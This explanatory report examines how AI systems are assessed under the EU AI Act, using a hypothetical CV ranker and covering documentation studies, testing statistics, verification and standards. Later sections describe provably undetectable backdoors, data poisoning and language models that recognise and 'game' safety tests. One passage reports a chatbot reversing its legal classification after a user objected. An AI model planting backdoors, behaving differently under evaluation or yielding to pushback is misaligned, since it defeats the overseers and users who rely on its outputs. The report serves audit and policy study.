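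In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary when it clears a device, so the documents are easier to compare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The summaries stated a sample size for 46.7% of these devices, described the demographics of the study's patients for only 4.5%, and reported any assessment of bias for 8.7%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and healthy patients whom a device classifies correctly. Demographic reporting seems to have improved from a very low base. Here too, the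 summaries may omit information that the FDA received.

That distinction makes little difference to a purchaser or a patient, because neither can use a figure that only the regulator has seen. But it matters a great deal for predicting what Annex IV files will contain, because the public scores show only the minimum that the makers had recorded, and the confidential files could be much fuller.

### Behind the published documents

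Interviews give some idea of what companies have in their own records. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 14 people in the EU who work on machine-learning systems. Ten had technical roles, mostly in large companies, and four worked in legal and compliance in the audit industry. The interviewers presented hypothetical situations, including one where the team had to prepare for an audit of its data, and asked what would realistically happen.

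Many participants said they could produce some evidence, such as accuracy checks or examples of bias tests, but would struggle to provide everything that the GDPR and the AI Act require. One engineer could produce the previous month's test results but no record of each stage the data had passed through. A data scientist at a bank estimated that reconstructing the history of one data set would mean going through five teams and seven tools. The same person spent weeks every year turning technical work into a 200-page compliance report. Teams that wrote datasheets or model cards usually did so afterwards, and the documents soon went out of date. Code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis contained different accounts of the same data, and some teams noticed the contradictions only during an audit.

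Versioning software did not solve the problem, because it recorded that someone had added a field to the model but not why, or whether the company was entitled to use that data. Kroll's chain of traceability would break at this point for the CV ranker. The log might correctly identify version 3.2, and the entry for that version might correctly list career gaps as an input, without anyone being able to say who had decided to include them.

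The interviews can't show how common these shortcomings are, because the participants were only fourteen volunteers from the researchers' networks and industry events. The interviewers also had no access to the companies' systems to verify the accounts, and participants knew the GDPR much better than the AI Act. Still, people have little reason to invent shortcomings in their own records, and several of these shortcomings wouldn't be visible in a finished file. For example, a 200-page report may look complete even if someone assembled it once a year from memory and old messages.

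### Can a machine write or judge the file?

Some interviewees had tried using chatbots for documentation. The chatbots could summarise code but could not keep the documents up to date as the system changed. Producing text that looks right is much easier than keeping it up to date, as a test of automated assessment incidentally showed.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act. The researchers found little or no real technical documentation in public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems in eight fields, including hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, logging, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers aimed for compliance in a third of the excerpts and for a breach in the rest.

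Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts, with three reading each one. They rated how plausible it was that a large European company had written the excerpt, and the median score was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Good prose is therefore weak evidence that the process a file describes, or even the product, is real.

The experts also rated how probable it was that each system complied with the article, again from 1 to 5. They often disagreed. Three of them, for example, rated the same credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.651, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the variation came from one consistently strict rater and one consistently lenient one, and excluding them raises alpha to 0.786.

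Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.863, and differed from the experts by more than one point on only seven of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, with 0.624, and was lenient, rating 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts.

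Gemini's 0.863 shows that a good model can read an excerpt and reach roughly the verdict that a small panel would. It does not show that Gemini judges better than lawyers, because their 0.651 is a different statistic that measures how well individuals agree with one another. A median of three also smooths out disagreements. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well come closer to the panel's verdict.

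A better automated assessor would still face the same limitation, because the benchmark's faults are all in the text. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to describe, for example, a system with inadequate human oversight, and it wrote a description in which a careful reader could find the inadequacy. Real providers have strong reasons to hide such faults. They may also learn which phrases an automated assessor rates highly, a risk that Marino and colleagues raise themselves. And since the systems are fictional, no statement in the excerpts can misdescribe a real product. A language model might therefore help an overworked authority with a first review, pointing out missing and vague entries in hundreds of files, provided that someone checks the files it passes.

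The tools already available to companies online are less ambitious. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of them, selected from an initial 45. Eight are questionnaires that lead the user to a risk category, two are chatbots, and two analyse material such as documentation or test results. The most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers ran six scenarios, including one about a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight questionnaires and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

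Ten of the 12 tools addressed whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements, and none of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of them. The software firm could therefore learn that its ranker is high-risk without learning what to write about its data. On average, 65% of the sentences in the tools' reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with roughly 13% to 23% in the collections of mostly scientific text that researchers use to study hedging. Some caution is proper when a tool lacks facts, but the reports seldom identified which fact would settle the matter. Of the 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that anyone could carry out.

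When one chatbot ran on GPT-4o, it classified a system as prohibited. Running on GPT-5, it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its classification from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a user whose system really is prohibited could object just as firmly.

Tao and colleagues measured which articles the tools covered and how they worded their reports, but did not try to establish the correct legal answer in every case. Two coders settled their differences by discussion and did not report how often they had disagreed. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's information was complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from it, a finding that depends little on the coders' judgement.

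### Finding false entries

None of these document studies could detect a well-written lie. An older study, *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came closer by comparing the FDA's clearance summaries for 119 medical devices with the makers' public marketing. For 15 devices (12.6%), the web pages advertised AI or used terms such as "machine learning", but the summary did not mention AI and the device was missing from the FDA's list of AI products. The study classed another eight as contentious. Each document might have scored well for completeness by itself. Readers cannot tell from the contradiction alone which document was wrong, because a maker could have exaggerated in its advertising, left something out of its application or added the feature later.

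| Study | Missing | Vague | Outdated | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, whole sections | No | No | No |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | Yes | Partly, through grades of detail | No | No |
| Wan and colleagues | Yes | Partly, where an indicator demands detail | No | No |
| Blankvoort and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the text contradicts itself |
| Fehr and colleagues | Yes, in public documents | Partly, through half points | No | No |
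| The two studies of FDA summaries | Yes, in public documents | Partly, where figures are incomplete | No | No |
| The study of FDA clearance and marketing | Yes, if the other document has the information | No | Possibly, as a contradiction | Possibly, as a contradiction |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, if participants admit it | Yes, if participants admit it | Yes, if participants admit it | Only conflicting accounts |
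| Marino and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No, because the systems are fictional |
| Tao and colleagues | Yes, in the tools' reports | Yes, in the tools' reports | No | Clear legal errors by the tools, but not false statements by users |

An assessor of the CV ranker could use the same method. The firm may advertise the ranker on its website for any office job, while the file mentions only warehouse and logistics jobs. The file may give the share of suitable women the ranker missed as 18%, while the test logs show that it missed 100 of 400, or 25%. But if someone had altered the logs to match the file, the assessor would have to run the 2,000 test applications through the ranker again to discover that the figure was false.

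## What can testing establish about an opaque system?

Rerunning the 2,000 applications requires no understanding of the network. The procedure is the same for a three-term formula and a model with billions of weights.

An assessor who tests an opaque CV ranker learns how often it fails on applications like those in the test, but not why. To find out how it scores a CV unlike any of those, the assessor has to test again, whereas someone who can read the ranker's formula can work out the score from it.

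### Which requirements become tests

Many of the Act's requirements have little to do with a system's behaviour. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's demands into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and matches them with 66 checks. Only 13 of these are tests, which evaluate the system empirically, while the other 53 are controls, which review documents, procedures or safeguards.

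| Requirement | Tests | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 5 | 2 | Test: extreme loads and unusual cases |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 | Test: whether the system gives understandable explanations of its outputs |
| Fairness | 2 | 3 | Test: fairness metrics for protected groups |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 | Test: whether data is encrypted |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 | Test: energy use |
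| Risk management | 1 | 8 | Test: anomalies after release |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 | Test: evidence of performance |
| Human oversight | 0 | 7 | Control: whether a person can take over at any time |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 | Control: whether a chart assigns responsibilities |
| Quality management | 0 | 4 | Control: whether management has issued a quality policy |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 4 | Control: whether the system keeps logs |

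The labels are debatable. No entry on human oversight is labelled a test, yet an assessor could sit at the recruiter's screen and try to move an applicant up the list. An assessor could also place ten good applicants near the bottom and count how many the recruiters move back up. For some entries that are labelled tests, the assessor only checks whether the provider has run one. Under the entry on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, the assessor examines whether such testing takes place.

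Buscemi and colleagues offer the mapping as a reference that others can extend, and illustrate it with one system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of Scania's vehicles. Another team might well find more than 13 tests, but testers still couldn't measure a quality policy or a retention period, so verifying compliance with much of the Act will mean reading files.

### How many trials a claim needs

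Suppose the software firm claims that its ranker loses part of the text in fewer than 1% of CVs. An assessor runs *n* CVs through it and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An assessor therefore needs roughly 300 trials without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and roughly 30,000 to support "below 1 in 10,000". A test of only 100 trials is weak evidence for the 1% claim, since a ranker that fails on exactly 1% of CVs has a 37% chance of completing it without a failure. If one failure turns up, the assessor needs about 475 trials in total, rather than 300, to support the same claim.

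The formula assumes independent trials. An assessor learns little more from three hundred lightly edited copies of one CV than from the original. The firm must also not have used the test applications to train or adjust the ranker.

Testing takes much longer when a failure can only be recognised by experts. A program can check 30,000 CVs for missing text overnight. To find out whether the system ranked suitable applicants too low, experienced recruiters must first judge the applicants themselves, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes per CV. Assessors can therefore hold technical faults to a much stricter limit than errors of judgement, although applicants are more likely to complain about errors of judgement.

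### Differences between groups

Comparing groups takes more data. Suppose the ranker really does put 20% of men but only 16% of women above the cut-off. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a difference that exists. The number of applicants they need in each group is then:

n ≈ 7.85 × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84] / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,450

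The factor 7.85 comes from the two conventions. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. With 400 men and 400 women, testers would miss the gap between 20% and 16% about two times in three.

In the firm's own test, the miss rate was 18% for women and 12% for men, a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, so the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the "six points" given in the technical file.

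Small groups are much harder to test. A group that makes up 1% of applicants has about 20 members among the firm's 2,000 test applications. In a group that size, selection rates of 20% and 16% differ by about one person. Even if all 20 were suitable and the ranker missed none of them, its true miss rate for the group could be as high as 14%.

A large comparison group helps, but however many other applicants the testers have, they still need about 700 members of the small group to detect a gap of this size. If that group makes up 1% of applicants, they need 70,000 applications, or 175 vacancies like the logistics company's.

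Intersections, such as older women from one ethnic minority, quickly produce groups of this size. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. Testing each at the 5% level would also produce one or two false alarms on average, even if the ranker treated everyone alike. Correcting for this requires still larger samples. When a firm reports "no significant difference" for a small group, the most likely reason is that the group had too few people to detect one.

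Testers can partly overcome the shortage by making pairs. They take 1,000 real CVs, change only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and compare the two scores. Since each CV serves as its own control, a smaller sample is enough, and the testers can create as many CVs for a rare group as they like. However, this test only detects a reaction to the name. It would miss the penalty for career gaps, which falls more heavily on women.

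### The tested population and use

An error rate measured in testing applies only to the population from which the test cases were drawn. The 3/n rule assumes that the next application comes from the same source as the last 300. If those were all for warehouse and logistics jobs, the result does not apply to accountants, and if none included a translated CV, it does not apply to translated CVs.

The way an employer uses the ranker matters too. An employer that reads the top 100 of 400 applications will overlook fewer good applicants than one that reads the top 20, even though both run the same version. The 18% in the file is correct for one cut-off, and an employer that chooses another has, in effect, an untested system. (The product and the applicants may also change after the test, which is a separate problem.)

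Random samples are also poor at finding rare faults. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the claimed accuracy on held-out data, but its spot checks will miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. If one CV in 100,000 sets off a fault in the ranker, a random sample of 2,000 has a 98% chance of containing no such CV.

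### What access to the inside adds

So far the assessor has needed only to send in CVs and read the scores. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access than this, and they distinguish several kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows in the CV case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Counting errors, comparing pairs of CVs |
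| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Noticing that two applicants with similar ranks were close to very different results |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | Searching systematically for CVs that the model gets wrong |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, the provider's own test results | Discovering that most of the training data came from one employer |

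A gradient lists how much the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. An auditor with only black-box access has to use trial and error to find a harmless edit that sharply lowers a good CV's score, while one with gradients can see which changes lower the score fastest and try those.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Provider staff who know the test cases in advance can correct the outputs for those cases and leave the flaw in place. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot study the parts of a system separately. A filter added after the model might hide its worst outputs, and the auditor would not know what happens when the filter fails.

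*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is compatible with the paper just discussed, although it seems to take the opposite side. It argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because this provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Source code and documentation show what a provider intended or recorded, whereas querying the product shows what it does. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed" to match behaviour in practice, since that depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

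Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. It calls for evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument about timing also matters less for a CV ranker, which is unlikely to do much harm before anyone buys it. But another of the paper's points does apply to the ranker. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and a test of the finished model covers only the model.

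Black-box access is enough to measure an ordinary error rate, and for that purpose an authority should prefer a count of the product's errors to any amount of reading about its design. The further kinds of access help auditors find faults that a random sample would miss and trace them to a cause. Developers can allow white-box access without giving away trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

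### Proving a property instead of sampling

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region, including inputs that nobody will ever test. A suitable property for the CV ranker would be that more relevant experience never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. The plus sign in front of the experience term is enough to prove this for the three-term formula.

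To check whether a neural network satisfies a property, a program starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain the output. If every output in that range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If the range is too wide to decide, the program splits the inputs into smaller regions and repeats the calculation for each. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no result.

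Researchers compare programs for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition, where a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, for which the programs had to show that altering certain pixels could not change its classification. Networks were included because someone considered them a useful challenge, so inclusion does not mean that a program proved every property of a network.

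Parameter counts also make the field look further ahead than it is, because some of the large networks take very few inputs. One network with 67 million parameters had only two inputs. The benchmark for transformers, the design behind large language models, used image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger than the largest of these. The entry closest to a CV ranker was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters that took 30 numbers as input.

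Even unlimited computing power would not remove the need for an exact specification. "No pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range" is exact, but nobody can write a comparable definition of "a suitable applicant" or "the same CV in different words". A software firm whose small network reads years of experience and diplomas from fixed fields might be able to prove the property about experience, but a firm that sends the whole CV to a language model could not with today's methods.

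Proofs also tend to assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly. In principle, one program could then prove a property and another refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule in 2026 but acknowledge that the verdict on cases very close to a limit can still depend on numerical details.

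### Backdoors that no tester can find

The faults discussed so far are accidents, but a dishonest developer could also hide one on purpose. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get the output they want by slightly altering an input. In the bank example, the company that trained the loan model could, for a fee, tell rejected customers how to change the requested amount slightly to guarantee approval. The CV ranker's developer could sell applicants a place in the top 20.

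Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about such backdoors. The first applies to any model tested through black-box access. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of online security already does, and that the testers have realistic limits on their computing power. A malicious developer can then produce a backdoored version of the model for which these testers cannot find even one input where it differs from the original. Every accuracy figure and every comparison between groups would therefore be the same for both versions.

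The second theorem concerns testers who can also see the weights and the training data. It is much narrower than the first, because the proof applies only to particular ways of training two simple kinds of model, one based on "random Fourier features" and the other a network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The theorem does not prove that backdoors in today's language models are invisible to white-box auditors, since the paper leaves other popular training methods as an open question.

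Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) narrow the threat further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showing that a backdoor can sometimes be weakened or removed without being detected, using only black-box access. Their method relies on mathematical properties of the correct answers, which judgments such as "suitable for this job" probably lack.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, for instance by marking certain CVs as "hired", cannot obtain the cryptographic protection of the 2022 theorems. The backdoor works only if the training process learns from the attacker's examples which inputs set it off. A defender who can inspect the model and has as many labelled examples as the attacker could run the same process and learn the same rule. Experiments on four language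 models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with the proof. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and may not have any until after an attack.

An authority therefore has a better chance of detecting sabotage by an outsider who tampers with the data than by a provider that controls the whole training process. No score on a black-box test can rule out sabotage by the provider, so protection against it has to come from knowing who trained the model and being able to check how they did it.

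### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a small network that turns a CV into a score, a large language model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. One model that the institute tested before its release considered in nearly all cases that it might be in an evaluation. In the *South China Morning Post* article *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models rose within months from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level.

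A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the result. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much this awareness changes results, or in which direction. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%.

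In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the fear that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

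These studies concern AI agents and safety tests, not CV rankers. But they bear on the paired CVs, because two applications that differ only in the names "Thomas" and "Fatima" look like a discrimination test. A language model that detected the test might score the pair more evenly than it would score two real applicants. Testers can reduce this risk by scoring each CV in a separate session and mixing the altered CVs with genuine applications. They should also compare the test scores with scores from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

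### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Medicine offers a precedent for approving systems that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work. Drug trials also have the same limits as tests of AI systems. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, the same 3/n rule supports only the conclusion that its rate is below 1 in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. A trial on adults does not establish the right dose for children, just as a test on warehouse applicants does not cover accountants.

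Aircraft are a weaker precedent. Engineers test them extensively, but they also understand the physics of a wing, and certification relies on analysis as well as test flights. Neural networks have to meet the same expectations. According to Ladner and colleagues, developers who want approval for safety-critical aircraft functions must use high-assurance design and verification methods and show the absence of "unintended functionalities". No black-box test could show that absence. Collins Aerospace has given the competition three networks, each with at most 262,000 parameters, that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. One property to prove is that small errors in the sensor readings do not change the estimate too much.

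The drug comparison fails in some respects too. Unlike a pill, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested, and a software update can change it after the test. Drug trials also measure outcomes patients care about, such as recovery, and assign treatment at random to rule out other explanations for the difference. The software firm's test only measures agreement with recruiters, who may have the same biases as the ranker.

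A closer equivalent would be to randomly assign some vacancies to the ranker and others to recruiters working alone, then compare how the people hired perform a year later. Even then, the employer would never learn how well the applicant ranked 230th would have done the job.

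## Who checks a provider's claims before the system is sold?

The software firm that makes the CV ranker checks its own claims. Before selling the first copy, it must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, makers of hiring tools do this alone. No authority has to approve the ranker, and nobody outside the firm has to read the technical file or rerun the 2,000 test applications before employers start using it.

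### Internal control and the notified body

Annex VI calls the provider's own check "internal control" and describes it in three steps:

1. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures by which the firm designs, tests, documents and corrects its products.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the ranker meets the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to accuracy.
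3. It verifies that the way it developed the ranker, and its plan for monitoring the product after sale, match the documentation.

The annex does not require a new test or a checker who had no part in building the system. The engineer who signed the test report could therefore also decide that a miss rate of 18% for women and 12% for men is acceptable.

Under Annex VII, a notified body chosen by the provider checks the claims. It first assesses the quality management system and then examines the technical documentation. If the body needs the training, validation and test data, the provider must give it full access. The body can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

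If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system.

In Casper and colleagues' terms, the assessor starts with outside-the-box access, adds black-box tests if the documents leave doubts, and gets white-box access last. This order is awkward for an assessor who suspects a hidden fault, because they cannot search inside the model until everything else has failed.

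| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including hiring, credit and exams | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the notified-body procedure applies | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
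| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

Recital 125 of the Act gives two reasons for treating hiring tools more leniently than face recognition. Professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and the risks of Annex III systems are of a different nature. A certifier who knows how to test a lift's brakes, for example, may have no routine for deciding whether a hiring tool's ranking is fair to women. The recital limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", and Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend it to the other Annex III systems later, after considering whether notified bodies have the capacity.

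### The declaration and the CE mark

After the assessment, the software firm signs an EU declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the ranker, state that it complies with the Act, list any harmonised standards the firm relied on, and confirm compliance with data protection law if the ranker processes personal data. The firm issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", which gives an authority or a court a named signatory if the declaration turns out to be wrong.

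The firm then adds the CE mark. For software the mark can be digital, as long as users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. The mark means that the firm has declared the ranker compliant, not that an authority has tested it, that its scores predict job performance, or that its error rates are low. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters. Few recruiters are likely to know that a CE mark without a number means the maker did the checking.

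### What "sufficiently transparent" means

Whoever does the assessment needs criteria to assess the system against. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The Act does not specify whether a score of 41 out of 100 would be enough for the recruiter, or whether the screen must also show which parts of the CV lowered the score and how often scores like this one are wrong. According to the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), legislators deliberately made such requirements abstract and left the detail to voluntary standards, which industry experts draft.

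The European Commission explains that following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, which shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a transparency standard required providers to display the three factors that most affected each score. A provider that did so would be presumed compliant even if recruiters regularly misread the display, and an authority that objected would have to prove that the system didn't comply.

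The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency, logging, human oversight and accuracy. So far it has cited only the standard on quality management, EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

It changes little for the CV ranker, because it covers the firm's procedures under Article 17 and none of the requirements for the system itself. A firm can follow excellent procedures and still sell a ranker that misses too many suitable women. Many small firms will also have less to do under Article 17, because in July 2026 the European Union extended a simplified form of quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies.

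The standards that would help the recruiter most belong to a series called prEN 18229, where "prEN" marks a draft. In July 2026 Luxembourg's standards body listed all three parts as still in development, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026):

- Part 1, on logging, went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that the corresponding international standard had reached its final draft.
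- Part 2, on transparency, is further behind. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a draft for comment dated January 2027.
- Part 3, on human oversight, was open for public comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

"Sufficiently transparent" therefore has no agreed technical meaning yet, and the rules for hiring tools are due to apply in December 2027. The finished standard may not answer the recruiter's question either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's transparency part as not specific to any sector, so it has to suit a credit scorer and a border-control system as well as a CV ranker.

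To catch up, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that, as an exceptional measure, a draft that gets a positive result at the enquiry can skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that the drafting committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the transparency draft takes this route, a charity could point out at the enquiry that recruiters cannot understand the prescribed information, and the first edition could still be published unchanged and give providers the presumption of conformity.

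Outsiders also struggle to see how the committee makes decisions. A complainant told the European Ombudsman that the public has no access to the committee's agendas, minutes or membership information. The Ombudsman considered these significant issues because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The Commission has some control, since its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and it reviews each finished standard against the Act before citing it. But this review is better at catching a clause that contradicts the law than one that barely satisfies it.

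Standards affect who checks a system as well as what they check for. A provider of a face recognition system can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications. A similar rule now applies to some Annex I products. Where product law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by following standards, the amended Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Such manufacturers need a notified body until those standards or specifications are available, after which some outside checks will become optional.

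### Are there enough notified bodies?

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025. The Omnibus does not include the number designated, but it suggests that the work was well behind schedule in July 2026. According to Recital 2, national frameworks for conformity assessment were late, and several amendments are meant to increase capacity quickly.

The assessors available soonest are the organisations that already certify products such as medical devices and lifts. Under the amended Article 43(3), they can assess the AI in these products without a separate designation if an authority has already examined their independence, staff and in-house expertise under the product law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about when this 18-month interim power ends. A body that applies on the last day would give its authority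 roughly six months to decide before the Annex I rules start, and the article does not cover assessments already under way if the decision comes late.

The Omnibus also lets these bodies submit a single application covering both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law has such a procedure. This reduces paperwork but does not increase the number of people who can test a neural network.

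A new Annex XIV is meant to stop a body designated for one kind of system from assessing another that it doesn't understand. Of its 22 codes, 11 refer to product laws, three to biometric uses, and eight to technologies such as machine learning on text or images and generative AI. A body that wants to assess software for reading X-rays would apply for both the medical devices code, AIP 0111, and the image code, AIH 0204. An authority could then refuse a body that knows medical devices but has nobody who understands image models.

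There is no code for hiring, credit or education because no notified body has a role there. If the Commission used its power to extend outside assessment to CV rankers, it would probably have to add a code, and notified bodies would have to recruit staff who understand hiring.

### Should providers assess themselves?

The software firm knows its ranker better than an outside assessor could. It has the code, the logs and the people who labelled the data, and it can check a new version the day it is finished. If every provider had to wait for one of the few notified bodies, the wait would delay fixes as well as new products. A small firm might also struggle to pay the fee.

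The cost argument is weaker than it sounds. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of the price. But such a small budget limits what an assessment can cover. If recruiters cost €50 an hour, €7,500 pays for 150 hours. Having them judge the 2,000 test applications afresh at three minutes each would take 100 hours, leaving only €2,500 for examining the data, the code and the firm's procedures.

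Self-assessment creates an obvious conflict of interest, even when the firm has the expertise to judge its own system. The firm loses sales if it decides that its ranker is not ready, while a lenient decision mainly harms applicants. This conflict matters most where the firm is the only judge before sale, as when it decides whether the six-point gap between women and men is acceptable. Facts such as the miss rate are less of a concern because an authority can recount them later from the logs.

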